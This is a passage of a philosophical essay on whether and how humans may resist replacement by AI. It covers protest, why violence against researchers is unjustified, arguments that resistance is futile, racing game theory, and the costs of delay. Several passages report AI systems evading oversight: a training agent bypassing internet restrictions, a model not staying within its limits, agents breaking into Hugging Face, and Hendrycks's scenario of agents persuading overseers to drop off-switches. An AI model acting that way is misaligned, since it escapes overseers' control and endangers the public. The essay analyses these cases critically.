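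Americans can still resist through legislation and elections. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a regulatory structure. It also reports that the industry is spending heavily on lobbying and election campaigns to prevent stronger rules. If that money keeps blocking changes that most voters want, the case for a sit-in becomes stronger. It is stronger still for people abroad who cannot vote in American elections. A sit-in also has to be proportionate. Delaying staff by an hour is acceptable, but blocking a road that ambulances use is not.

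Delmas would go further than Rawls and allow some covert or offensive disobedience. Crooked Timber agrees that much resistance to unjust societies must be covert to work. An employee who secretly gives a regulator proof of a hidden danger may break a confidentiality agreement, but this could be the only way to warn people. If she published the dangerous model itself, however, she would spread the danger she wanted to prevent. Jessup-Little's review of Delmas's book, *A Duty to Resist*, notes that Delmas also places constraints on people who disobey on principle.

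### Why the case for violence fails

Force against an attacker is justified because it stops the attack. Hurting an AI researcher would not stop the development of AI, so the right to use force to save one life does not justify attacking AI developers, even if eight billion lives are at stake.

Violence is not necessary while people can still use other means. In 2026, employees organised across rival companies, legislators announced a bill and chief executives called for a slowdown. These efforts may fail, but people have not exhausted them.

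Violence would also be very unlikely to succeed. Companies in several countries are developing advanced AI, and colleagues or rivals would continue the work of anyone who was hurt. Frightened companies would become more secretive, and governments would have an excuse to treat peaceful critics as a threat. A joint slowdown requires competitors and governments to trust each other, and an attack would make that harder.

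Violence would be disproportionate even with stakes this high, because an attacker has no good reason to think he is more likely to prevent the catastrophe than to bring it closer. He would be inflicting a certain harm for no expected benefit. On paper, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people is worth eight lives, but that calculation leaves out the chance that the attack makes the catastrophe more likely.

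Liability is another problem. A gunman about to shoot has made himself liable to defensive force, but the case for liability is much weaker for a researcher who is one of thousands contributing to an uncertain future threat, especially if harming her would not remove it. Some researchers, like Hubinger, are trying to reduce the threat, and security guards, relatives and passers-by are not responsible for it at all.

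A successionist could also use the argument for violence, claiming that the stakes justified attacking campaigners who he believed were preventing a utopia for trillions of AI successors. A rule that let people kill whenever they predicted high enough stakes would put everyone in danger from fanatics who were sure of their predictions. The argument does not apply at all in the dying-out and merging cases, because the people it would target are making free choices about their own lives.

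Using force against machines is different if they are already killing people. In the killing case, once the network of AI systems had ignored the order to stop and begun to cover the farmland, people could disable it in self-defence. A government that enforces a ban on dangerous AI also relies on force, since it can seize equipment and imprison people who defy it. But it acts under public laws, and the accused can defend themselves in court. An individual attacker would make the rule, judge who had broken it and enforce it himself, based on his own forecast.

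## Whether resistance is futile, and whether futility is an excuse

Refusing to build dangerous AI systems, or campaigning against them, may look pointless if AI will replace humanity whatever anyone does. Futility excuses people from resisting only if both the factual claim that nothing they do can prevent replacement and the moral claim that people have no duty to resist what they cannot prevent are true.

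### Three arguments that nobody can stop it

Richard Sutton, who compares AI systems to children, gave a short argument for the factual claim in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It goes roughly as follows:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
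4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.
5. Therefore AI systems, or humans whom AI has augmented, will succeed us.

The conclusion covers both the merging and sidelining cases. It sets no date, although Sutton said that superintelligent agents will take several decades to build, according to *Experience beats knowledge*, a report from the National University of Singapore. He told the audience there that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good." He was more careful with Patel, and allowed that succession could turn out well or badly.

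The third step does not follow from the first. Countries can agree to ban one thing while disagreeing about how to run the world, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly broke it, so a ban on superintelligence would need better inspections. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton argued against centralised control of AI based on fear, so he is recommending that people leave the first step as it is.

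The fourth step is also less certain than it sounds, because greater intelligence does not always bring power. Physicists, for example, rarely run countries. The step is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is very large, as it is between humans and chimpanzees, but even then the more intelligent beings have to want power or be given it.

Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable. A change is voluntary only for people who could have refused it. If succession will happen whatever people choose, nobody can refuse it, and some will get it against their will.

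Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes a different argument, intended as a warning, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection needs only things that vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and AI systems could meet all these conditions. Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other firms will copy it. Agents that make themselves essential to a power grid, or persuade their overseers that an off-switch is an unnecessary risk, will be harder to remove. One careful developer could not prevent this, because less careful developers' systems would outcompete its own. The process could also be fast, since many generations of AI systems might pass in a few minutes.

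Hendrycks argues for intervening rather than giving up. He proposes designing AI systems' motivations carefully, constraining what the systems can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. These proposals make sense because which systems spread depends on their environment, and people still control much of it. Wolves became dogs partly because humans fed and bred the tame ones. If regulators shut down every AI agent that broke the law and fined its owner more than the agent had earned, law-abiding agents would spread instead. But this works only while people can still inspect the agents and shut them down, so Hendrycks's argument is a reason to act early.

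In *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, defend the strongest version of the claim that resistance is futile. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor however people try to direct it. Their evidence, which Drago quotes at length in *Technocalvinism*, is that isolated societies keep inventing the same things. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, street grids, currency and the number zero. The founders infer that technologies appear almost by themselves once the conditions are right. They argue that AI systems that replace workers will be more useful than tools that assist them, so somebody will build them, and people can only choose whether to hurry this along or wait for others to do it.

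Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replies that societies often fail to adopt useful technologies available to them. The peoples of Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys and built long paved roads, but they had no carts. More recently, governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal. The Mechanize founders answer such examples by saying that people can restrict a technology such as nuclear power when something else does the same job, but not one that gives a unique and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. Drago objects that no evidence could count against this claim, because the founders could say of any technology people gave up that its advantage wasn't decisive.

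This is a good objection to the claim that everything arrives in a fixed order. It is weaker against the claim that AI will eventually replace human workers, since Mexico did eventually get carts. Drago also points out that Mechanize is recruiting, which it wouldn't need to do if its goal were inevitable. But people can want to speed up something they expect to happen anyway, and the founders say they are doing this.

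Even if they are right about automation, replacement does not follow directly. Machines could do all the work while people kept control of the courts, although the account of gradual disempowerment gives reasons to think this would be difficult. Chin and colleagues observe that control exists at different levels, and that people can lose it at a less important level without losing it at a more important one. A town that cannot stop AI systems from setting the price of bread might still choose its own judges. *Human agency at stake*, an essay posted on LessWrong, similarly accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

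The Mechanize founders also expect an automated world to be very good. Keller says in *Water Above the Ocean* that they spend only a paragraph and a half on this and give no evidence. Keller agrees with them that how an economy produces things largely determines what its society is like, and finds AI more worrying for that reason. If people lose their economic role, a determinist should expect their society to change whether they like it or not.

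### Dafoe on what competition can force

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. Some scholars in the 1960s and 1970s described technology almost as if it had a will. Later historians studied particular inventions closely and found people arguing, guessing and making choices. Dafoe thinks both groups noticed something real. People make choices in the short run and on a small scale, but over centuries, groups that adopt an advantageous technology gain resources at the expense of groups that do not. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that technology only opens a door, and that military and economic competition "forces us through."

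Dafoe's main example is Japan. In the seventeenth century its rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. According to Dafoe, Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years and lost the skill of making them, though some historians doubt that it gave them up so completely. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and handed out white flags so that the Japanese could signal him to stop firing. Within about 15 years a revolution had begun to modernise the country.

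The Japanese eventually gave in, but they held out for several generations, and that delay matters. If people could wait 200 years before building AI that might kill everyone, nobody alive today would die from it. But Japan was an island, and Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubts that a country on the plains of Asia could have done the same. A country that gave up advanced AI on its own would face pressure from foreign companies and armies, much as Japan did from Perry.

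The example is weaker evidence of what would happen if every major power held back together. Perry could force Japan to change only because the United States had steamships and Japan did not. Under an effective worldwide ban, no country would have an equivalent advantage, although a secret project might produce one. Dafoe's theory is therefore a strong objection to one country holding back alone, but a much weaker objection to a treaty. He also notes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

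Dafoe also worries about how hard it is to steer technology towards safer designs. Someone has to find two designs that would both work, predict the consequences of each, and persuade people with money to choose the better one. He wants reformers to put their effort where the effect will last, because competition can undo what they achieve elsewhere. This advice about how to resist would make little sense if resistance were always futile.

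### Technologies that people have held back

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists cases in which people held back technologies that looked valuable. The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Countries have barely pursued genetic engineering of human babies, even without a treaty against it, and a court in China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of twin girls. Governments and the public have also restricted nuclear power and genetically modified food.

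People therefore hold back from technologies fairly often, and fear can be enough to stop them. Some of this restraint was probably a mistake, as the vaccine ban may have been, but the cases are still evidence against the claim that people build whatever they can.

None of these technologies seemed likely to make a country both much richer and much more powerful within a few years, as advanced AI might. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Several countries that could have built them decided not to, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. So people have limited even a technology that gives a decisive military advantage, though they have not eliminated it.

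Limiting AI to nine countries, however, might not be enough. In the killing case, a single system that nobody could stop would kill people everywhere, so a ban would have to be almost universal, like the ban on commercial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In one respect AI would be easier to control than cloning or germ warfare, because training the most capable systems takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But if researchers find ways to train equally capable systems on far fewer chips, inspectors will have to look for much smaller projects.

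### What AI companies and governments did in 2026

AI companies can stop for a while without a treaty, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*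 that the company had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

The pauses must have been expensive. But OpenAI was reacting to accidents in its own systems, and it presented the pauses as temporary. Between the first and the second, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model yet. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that the company would give up superintelligence.

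Anthropic's record is mixed too. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier," which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal whatever others did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. The other two need the agreement of competitors and governments.

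The American government has so far refused to slow down AI development. In late September, CBS News and the Associated Press quoted President Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would never "stifle" AI. But in the same week, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios. Neither country promised to build less, but governments that regularly discuss accidents may find it easier to agree on limits later, especially after a serious accident.

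The evidence supports the claim that competition makes restraint difficult, especially for a company or country acting alone, but not the stronger claim that replacement is inevitable.

### "If we stop, others will build it"

People in the industry often defend racing by saying others will build dangerous AI if they do not. Whether this is a good reason, even from a selfish point of view, depends on how the outcomes compare. Suppose two companies each decide whether to hold back or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company, and its rival faces the same choice.

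| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 | 4 |
| You race alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| You hold alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, you do better by racing whatever your rival does. If your rival holds back, you get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, and if your rival races, you get 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both race and get 2, although you could both have had 3 by holding back.

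In the assurance game, the best outcome for each company is that both hold, so a company's choice should depend on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds with probability *q*, holding is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. Holding is therefore better if the rival is more than 50% likely to hold.

Which game the companies are playing depends largely on what the winner gets. If the winner will control its AI and become enormously rich, the prisoner's dilemma may be the right model. If the winner will probably lose control of its AI, nobody should want to win, and the assurance game fits better. If any company that builds superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, racing has no advantage, because you would die whether you came first or second. Much of the disagreement about whether companies have to race is therefore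 about how dangerous the technology is.

The 50% threshold depends on the payoffs. If holding alone would be a disaster, worth −2 instead of 1, a company in the assurance game should hold only if its rival is more than 80% likely to hold too. A company may see the situation this way if it considers itself careful and its competitors reckless.

Governments can change both what companies expect of each other and the payoffs. Inspections of each company's data centres make it easier for its rivals to believe that it is holding back. A penalty can change the payoffs so that companies no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. If a regulator took 2 points from any company that raced, racing would be worth 2 against a rival that held back and 0 against one that raced. Holding back would be worth 3 and 1 respectively, so it would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

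Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose each company in the assurance game thinks the other is 60% likely to hold. Holding is then worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, so both hold. If a widely read essay arguing that nobody will ever hold back lowers that probability to 40%, holding is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so both race. Someone who keeps announcing that the race cannot be stopped therefore makes it harder to stop. OpenAI's pauses may have had the opposite effect, since competitors saw a leading company hold back. Anthropic's new policy is less reassuring, because if three companies were level and each would pause only with a significant lead, none of them would pause.

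Grace uses more complicated models to show that going slowly can be best even where most people would see a clear case for racing. As a simplified example, suppose a rival's system has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If you race, you have an even chance of finishing first but no time for safety research, so your own system is just as dangerous and the risk stays at 20%. If you slow down and publish safety research that makes your rival's system half as dangerous, you will lose the race, but the risk falls to 10%. Racing would still be better only if your rival's victory were bad enough in other ways to outweigh the added risk.

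These calculations consider only what is good for the players. They leave out people such as a herder in Mongolia, who would die if the players lost control of AI. A prisoner's dilemma can explain why a company is tempted to risk his life, but it doesn't make doing so permissible.

Bernard Williams discussed a similar excuse in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, could take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone more enthusiastic. A utilitarian would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored each person's special responsibility for their own actions. An engineer who builds a dangerous system because others would have built it is still one of the people who built it. The excuse is better when taking part reduces the danger, as Evan Hubinger's safety work at Anthropic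 may do, but then the justification is the reduced danger, and the engineer needs evidence of it.

### What "ought implies can" excuses

Philosophers often attribute to Immanuel Kant the principle that "ought" implies "can," meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. A woman who sees a man drowning below a cliff, and has no rope and no way down, has no duty to pull him out. Likewise, if nobody can prevent replacement, nobody has a duty to prevent it.

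The principle excuses less than it seems to. The woman on the cliff can still ring the coastguard. A dentist who cannot prevent replacement can write to her member of parliament, and she may be able to influence the terms of replacement even if it will happen whatever she does. The duty to resist includes delaying replacement, which people might be able to do even if they cannot prevent it for ever.

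People also say they cannot do something when they mean they will not. A man who throws his rubbish into the road may say he cannot bring himself to carry it home. The philosopher David Estlund argues that being too selfish to do something does not remove the requirement to do it. When an official says that humanity cannot stop building dangerous AI, he usually means that companies want the profits and governments want the power. Those motives make a campaign to stop it less likely to succeed, and anyone planning one has to take them into account, but they do not excuse the companies and governments.

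What people can do also changes over time. A bus driver who gets drunk before her shift cannot safely drive the children home, so she should not try. She is still to blame, because she made herself unable to do her job. Similarly, if people today let AI systems take over the courts and the power grid when they could have prevented it, their later inability to regain control will not excuse them, though it will excuse their grandchildren, who never had the choice. In the sidelining case, the principle therefore gives people a reason to resist before they lose the ability.

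Finally, even if the Mechanize founders are right that the future of AI is already fixed, it may be fixed partly by what people do about it. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus gave a similar answer to an ancient puzzle called the lazy argument, in which a sick man reasons that he is fated either to recover or to die, so he has no reason to call a doctor. Chrysippus replied that the man might be fated to recover *because* he called the doctor. The lazy argument works only if the outcome would be the same whatever people did, and neither Sutton nor the Mechanize founders have shown that.

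### Whether one person makes a difference

Someone could accept that humanity can prevent its replacement by AI and still see no reason to act herself. If 100,000 people write to a minister about AI, he will hardly notice one letter more or less, so each writer could conclude that her own letter makes no difference.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan answered this kind of objection in 2011 with an example about buying chicken. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Most customers have no effect on his order, but one in every 25 causes him to order 25 more. A customer who doesn't know where she is in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 birds to die, so on average her purchase causes one bird's death. Likewise, if the minister reconsiders his policy after every thousandth letter, the dentist has a one in a thousand chance of making him reconsider.

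A tiny chance of success can matter a great deal when the stakes are high enough. If replacement meant killing all 8.2 billion people, an evening of campaigning with a one in ten million chance of preventing it would save 820 lives in expectation, so it would be strange to call it pointless.

A chance of one in ten million is realistic for some political acts. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that a voter in one of a few closely contested states had about that chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election. Even if there were only a one in a thousand chance that the election would determine whether everyone died, an hour spent voting would save 0.82 lives in expectation, which is still a lot.

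The calculation also has to include the chance of making things worse. A campaigner might help pass a badly written law that drives AI research into secret laboratories. If her one in ten million chance of saving everyone came with a one in eleven million chance of causing everyone's death, the expected benefit would shrink from 820 lives to about 75, and a slightly greater danger would make it negative. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, so the example cannot show that a particular campaign is worth joining. It shows only that being one among millions does not make a person's contribution worthless.

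Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan that some collective problems have no exact point at which one more person makes the difference. A minister gradually becomes more worried as letters arrive, instead of waiting for the thousandth. There may be no letter without which he would have decided differently. If so, the dentist cannot be sure that her letter has any chance of being decisive, and Kagan's calculation requires such a chance.

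Nefsky does not conclude that the dentist has no reason to write. In a 2017 paper, she argued that a person can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. Acting can help if the outcome is still open and might fail to come about partly because too few people act. If a campaign might fail for lack of support, a new supporter contributes to its success, even if no single supporter is decisive. But a letter sent after the minister has changed his mind and the law has passed does not help.

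Together these replies give the dentist a reason to write whether or not the minister has a threshold. The reason may still be weak, because Nefsky's account leaves open how much anyone has to contribute, and Kagan's calculation depends on probabilities that people can only guess. The objection has even less force for an engineer who works on the most capable models, because a small team may depend on her, and she might be able to delay a dangerous project by herself.

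### Resisting without hope

Nobody in 2026 has good evidence that resisting replacement is hopeless. The retired bus driver in the sidelining case does have such evidence, because a large majority has already voted to return the courts to human control and nothing has changed. Whether she may or must keep resisting is a separate question, and philosophers have discussed similar questions about people who had no chance of winning.

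Resistance that harms nobody else needs no prospect of success to be permissible. If the bus driver stands outside the court every Monday with a sign, she gives up only her own time. But philosophers usually say that harming someone in self-defence is permissible only if it has a reasonable chance of success. The philosopher Daniel Statman tested this condition in 2008 on the uprising in the Warsaw ghetto. In April 1943, German forces entered the ghetto to deport its remaining Jews, most of whom the Nazis intended to murder. Several hundred fighters with pistols and home-made grenades resisted for almost a month. They knew they could not defeat the Germans and that almost all of them would die. If defensive violence must have a reasonable chance of saving the victims, it seems they should not have fought, which is very hard to believe.

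Statman's solution is that the fighters were also defending their honour. The Germans were treating them as beings whom anyone could kill without resistance, and by fighting back they rejected that treatment. They could succeed in this even though they could not save their lives. But nearly any act of resistance could succeed in this sense, so the requirement of success would rule out hardly any violence. The other conditions on violence, such as liability, would have to limit it instead.

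Those conditions still rule out attacks on AI researchers, who are nothing like the armed men who came to take the ghetto fighters to their deaths. Statman's argument is more relevant to the killing case, where people may go on trying to disable the machines even when they know there are too many.

Whether people *must* resist without hope is a harder question. Bernard Boxill approached it in 1976 through a dispute between two Black American leaders, Booker T. Washington, who had advised Black Americans to put economic progress before protest, and W. E. B. Du Bois, who thought that people who stayed silent about the wrongs done to them would lose their self-respect. Boxill defended protest by arguing that people with self-respect want to know that they have it. Someone who pretends for years to accept an injustice may no longer be able to tell whether he is pretending. Protesting gives him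 evidence that he still believes in his rights, even if he persuades nobody.

Thomas Hill argued in 1973 that people have a duty not to be servile, meaning that they should not act as if their own rights mattered less than other people's. In a later essay on symbolic protest, he added that a person can have reason to denounce a wrong to dissociate herself from it, even when doing so will change nothing. This could apply to an engineer whose employer will replace her on the day she resigns. Her resignation would not slow the project, but she would no longer be part of it and could explain why she left.

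For the bus driver, these arguments support a modest duty. She should not tell herself that her vote never mattered because the AI systems know best, unless she believes it. But she can respect herself without giving up her Mondays. If the systems cut off the income of anyone who protests, a mother who stays quiet to feed her children is not being servile, and she can still tell them at home that the vote should have counted. Boxill would warn her that years of silence might make it harder to keep believing that.

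The duty also depends on a wrong to protest against. In the merging case, only people pressured to change have such a complaint. In the dying-out case, nobody has taken anything from the last people, so if they are content with their choice, self-respect gives them no reason to resist it.

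## What resistance would cost, and whom it could wrong

Some people would lose a great deal even if resistance succeeded. Suppose governments agree to stop developing advanced AI for ten years, and in the fourth year a woman of 58 dies of motor neurone disease. If AI would have found a cure in time, she lost decades of life because of the ban. Losses like hers can outweigh a pro tanto duty to resist, so defenders of that duty have to estimate how large those losses are and ask whether resisting would wrong her.

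### How many lives a year's delay would cost

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second's delay in settling our supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, loses about 10^29 potential lives if its stars are used to support digital people. Counting only biological humans, he put the loss at more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction could lose all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in a billion. But he means the risk to intelligent life that originates on Earth,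 which could include happy AI successors.

People who care mainly about those alive today cannot dismiss the harm of delay so easily. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, 60 million people would die because of a year's delay. If the delay also lowers by *x* the chance that AI kills everyone, it saves *x* × 8.2 billion lives on average. The delay therefore saves more lives than it loses only if *x* is greater than 60 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.73 percentage points. The table changes one assumption at a time.

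| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year | 0.73 points |
| AI would prevent half of them | 0.37 points |
| AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone at launch, so the cures may never come | 0.59 points |
| An AI catastrophe would kill only half of humanity | 1.46 points |
| A cure would give each person ten more years, and a catastrophe would cost each person 40 | 0.18 points |

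Delaying cures by a year would lead to about as many deaths if they took ten years to reach everyone as if they reached everyone at once, because every stage of the rollout would come a year later. A ban would lead to fewer deaths if it covered only systems capable of replacing humanity and let researchers go on using narrower AI to design drugs.

Whether a year's delay could cut the risk by 0.73 percentage points depends on how high the risk is and how fast safety research reduces it. If the risk is 20% and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by two points, more than enough. If the risk is 5%, the same research cuts it by only half a point, and the delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

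*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building stronger systems. In the main scenario, the company has a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of its AI if it goes at full speed. If it does safety research first and accepts a delay of at most a year, that chance can fall to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and these figures start from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. Gan also points out that existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, so a company that stopped all research and only served its customers would add months of danger and learn nothing about safety.

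### Bostrom's surgery analogy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it, and he rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more if it succeeds. The second figure assumes that their yearly risk of dying stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

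Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. According to a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. The best delay tends to be shorter when progress is very fast, because the safety work is soon done, and when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

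These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant risk of dying of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million, because most people alive today will die much later. In his model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. With his numbers, this is 18.6%. With today's actual death rate of about 0.73%, it is about 6%, and the best delay rises from eight months to nearly twelve years. It would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the people alive now will grow older and die at a higher rate.

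The simplest model also does not account for who gains and who loses. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each would then count as an improvement, since the average is 42 years. Few people would accept that trade. His later models give less weight to extra years for people who already have very long lives, but this does not fully solve the problem. In one of them, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best policy is still to launch with a 20.6% chance of disaster.

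In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, including healthy teenagers. Häggström thinks the company should first get the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom does say that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

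Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay. A healthy young engineer who campaigns for a twenty-year ban should therefore recognise that someone with motor neurone disease cannot wait as long as she can.

The ban does more than fail to save that woman from her disease, because it stops people who are trying to help her, and blocking an ambulance is worse than failing to drive one. The ban can still be defended, since the police may stop an ambulance if its driver is about to drive into a crowded bus stop. The patient has a claim to be rescued, but not at a serious risk to the lives of people who have not agreed to it. If the risk from AI fell to the level we accept from ordinary ambulances, keeping the ban would wrong her.

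Those who impose a delay should also try to make it less deadly, for example by paying for medical research. Bostrom calculates that if medicine were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years for safer AI would be no more deadly than waiting less than ten years without that advance.

### Why waiting has a value of its own

The break-even calculation includes only one benefit of delay, which is making AI safer. Delay can also help people find out how dangerous AI is before they commit themselves. According to *Metis AI* (2026), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently later has value. They called this quasi-option value.

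Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI system has a hidden flaw that would make it kill everyone. Launching it now would kill 1.64 billion people on average. Suppose also that a year of testing has a 10% chance of revealing the flaw if it exists, but cannot repair it, and that nobody would launch the system if the flaw were found. Testing would then save 164 million lives on average, while the delay would lead to at most 60 million deaths. Even a 4% chance of revealing the flaw would justify the delay.

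Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model. People do best to launch soon if the system keeps passing its tests and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. This approach helps only if those in charge are willing to act on bad results.

Delay is also irreversible for the people who die during it. Waiting has the advantage that survivors can still launch AI later, whereas people killed by AI cannot reverse the decision to launch it. But a badly planned delay could waste this advantage. If people paused for ten years and learned nothing, they would face the same choice after 600 million deaths.

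People can also learn about AI by building it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, argue that restraint now keeps open the option of stopping later, but they think the 2023 call for a pause came too early, because the more powerful systems built since had not caused significant harm and developing them had taught people much about their benefits and dangers. Their paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack makes the earlier lack of harm less reassuring, but it also supports their point that people learn from building systems.

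Some experts doubt that an AI disaster would be irreversible. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from guests on a podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both considered human extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether people could recover from failures. If LeCun is right that they can, waiting is worth much less, because people could correct a mistake after launch.

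### AI as protection against other disasters

Banning advanced AI would leave people exposed to other dangers. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence that shared human goals could help prevent wars, counter new biological weapons and warn governments about the effects of their decisions. If people refused its help and then died in an engineered pandemic it could have stopped, their resistance would have led to the outcome they were trying to prevent.

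Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance that an engineered pandemic destroys humanity's future within a century at about 1 in 30, or 0.033 percentage points a year if spread evenly. If such a pandemic would kill everyone and AI would remove the danger completely, the cut in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay rises only from 0.73 to about 0.77 percentage points.

The argument makes a much greater difference to a total utilitarian, raising the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay from one in a billion to about one in 3,000. Ord put the risk from AI itself at 1 in 10, so a year of safety research would have to remove one three-hundredth of it. That seems achievable, though not indefinitely. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which weighs AI risk against these background dangers, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily accepting a few per cent of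 AI risk could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to a small group of older executives.

People who want AI to protect them still need a reason to trust it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the view that people need only make superintelligence share human goals, because it could then solve all their other problems. On that view, everything depends on getting those goals right, and a delay would give people more time to do so. But the timing of a delay matters too. Bostrom worries that systems just short of superintelligence might help people make more lethal biological weapons, so a pause that began too late could leave the world facing those weapons without a superintelligence to protect it.

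A protector could also sideline the people it protects. The retired bus driver might be very safe under AI systems that prevent every war and epidemic, but she could not dismiss those systems. People could get much of the same protection from vaccines, better ventilation and early-warning systems that they control themselves. If these failed and a pandemic was about to kill everyone, accepting AI rule would be better than dying, and the duty to resist being sidelined would give way.

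### Surveillance and concentrated power

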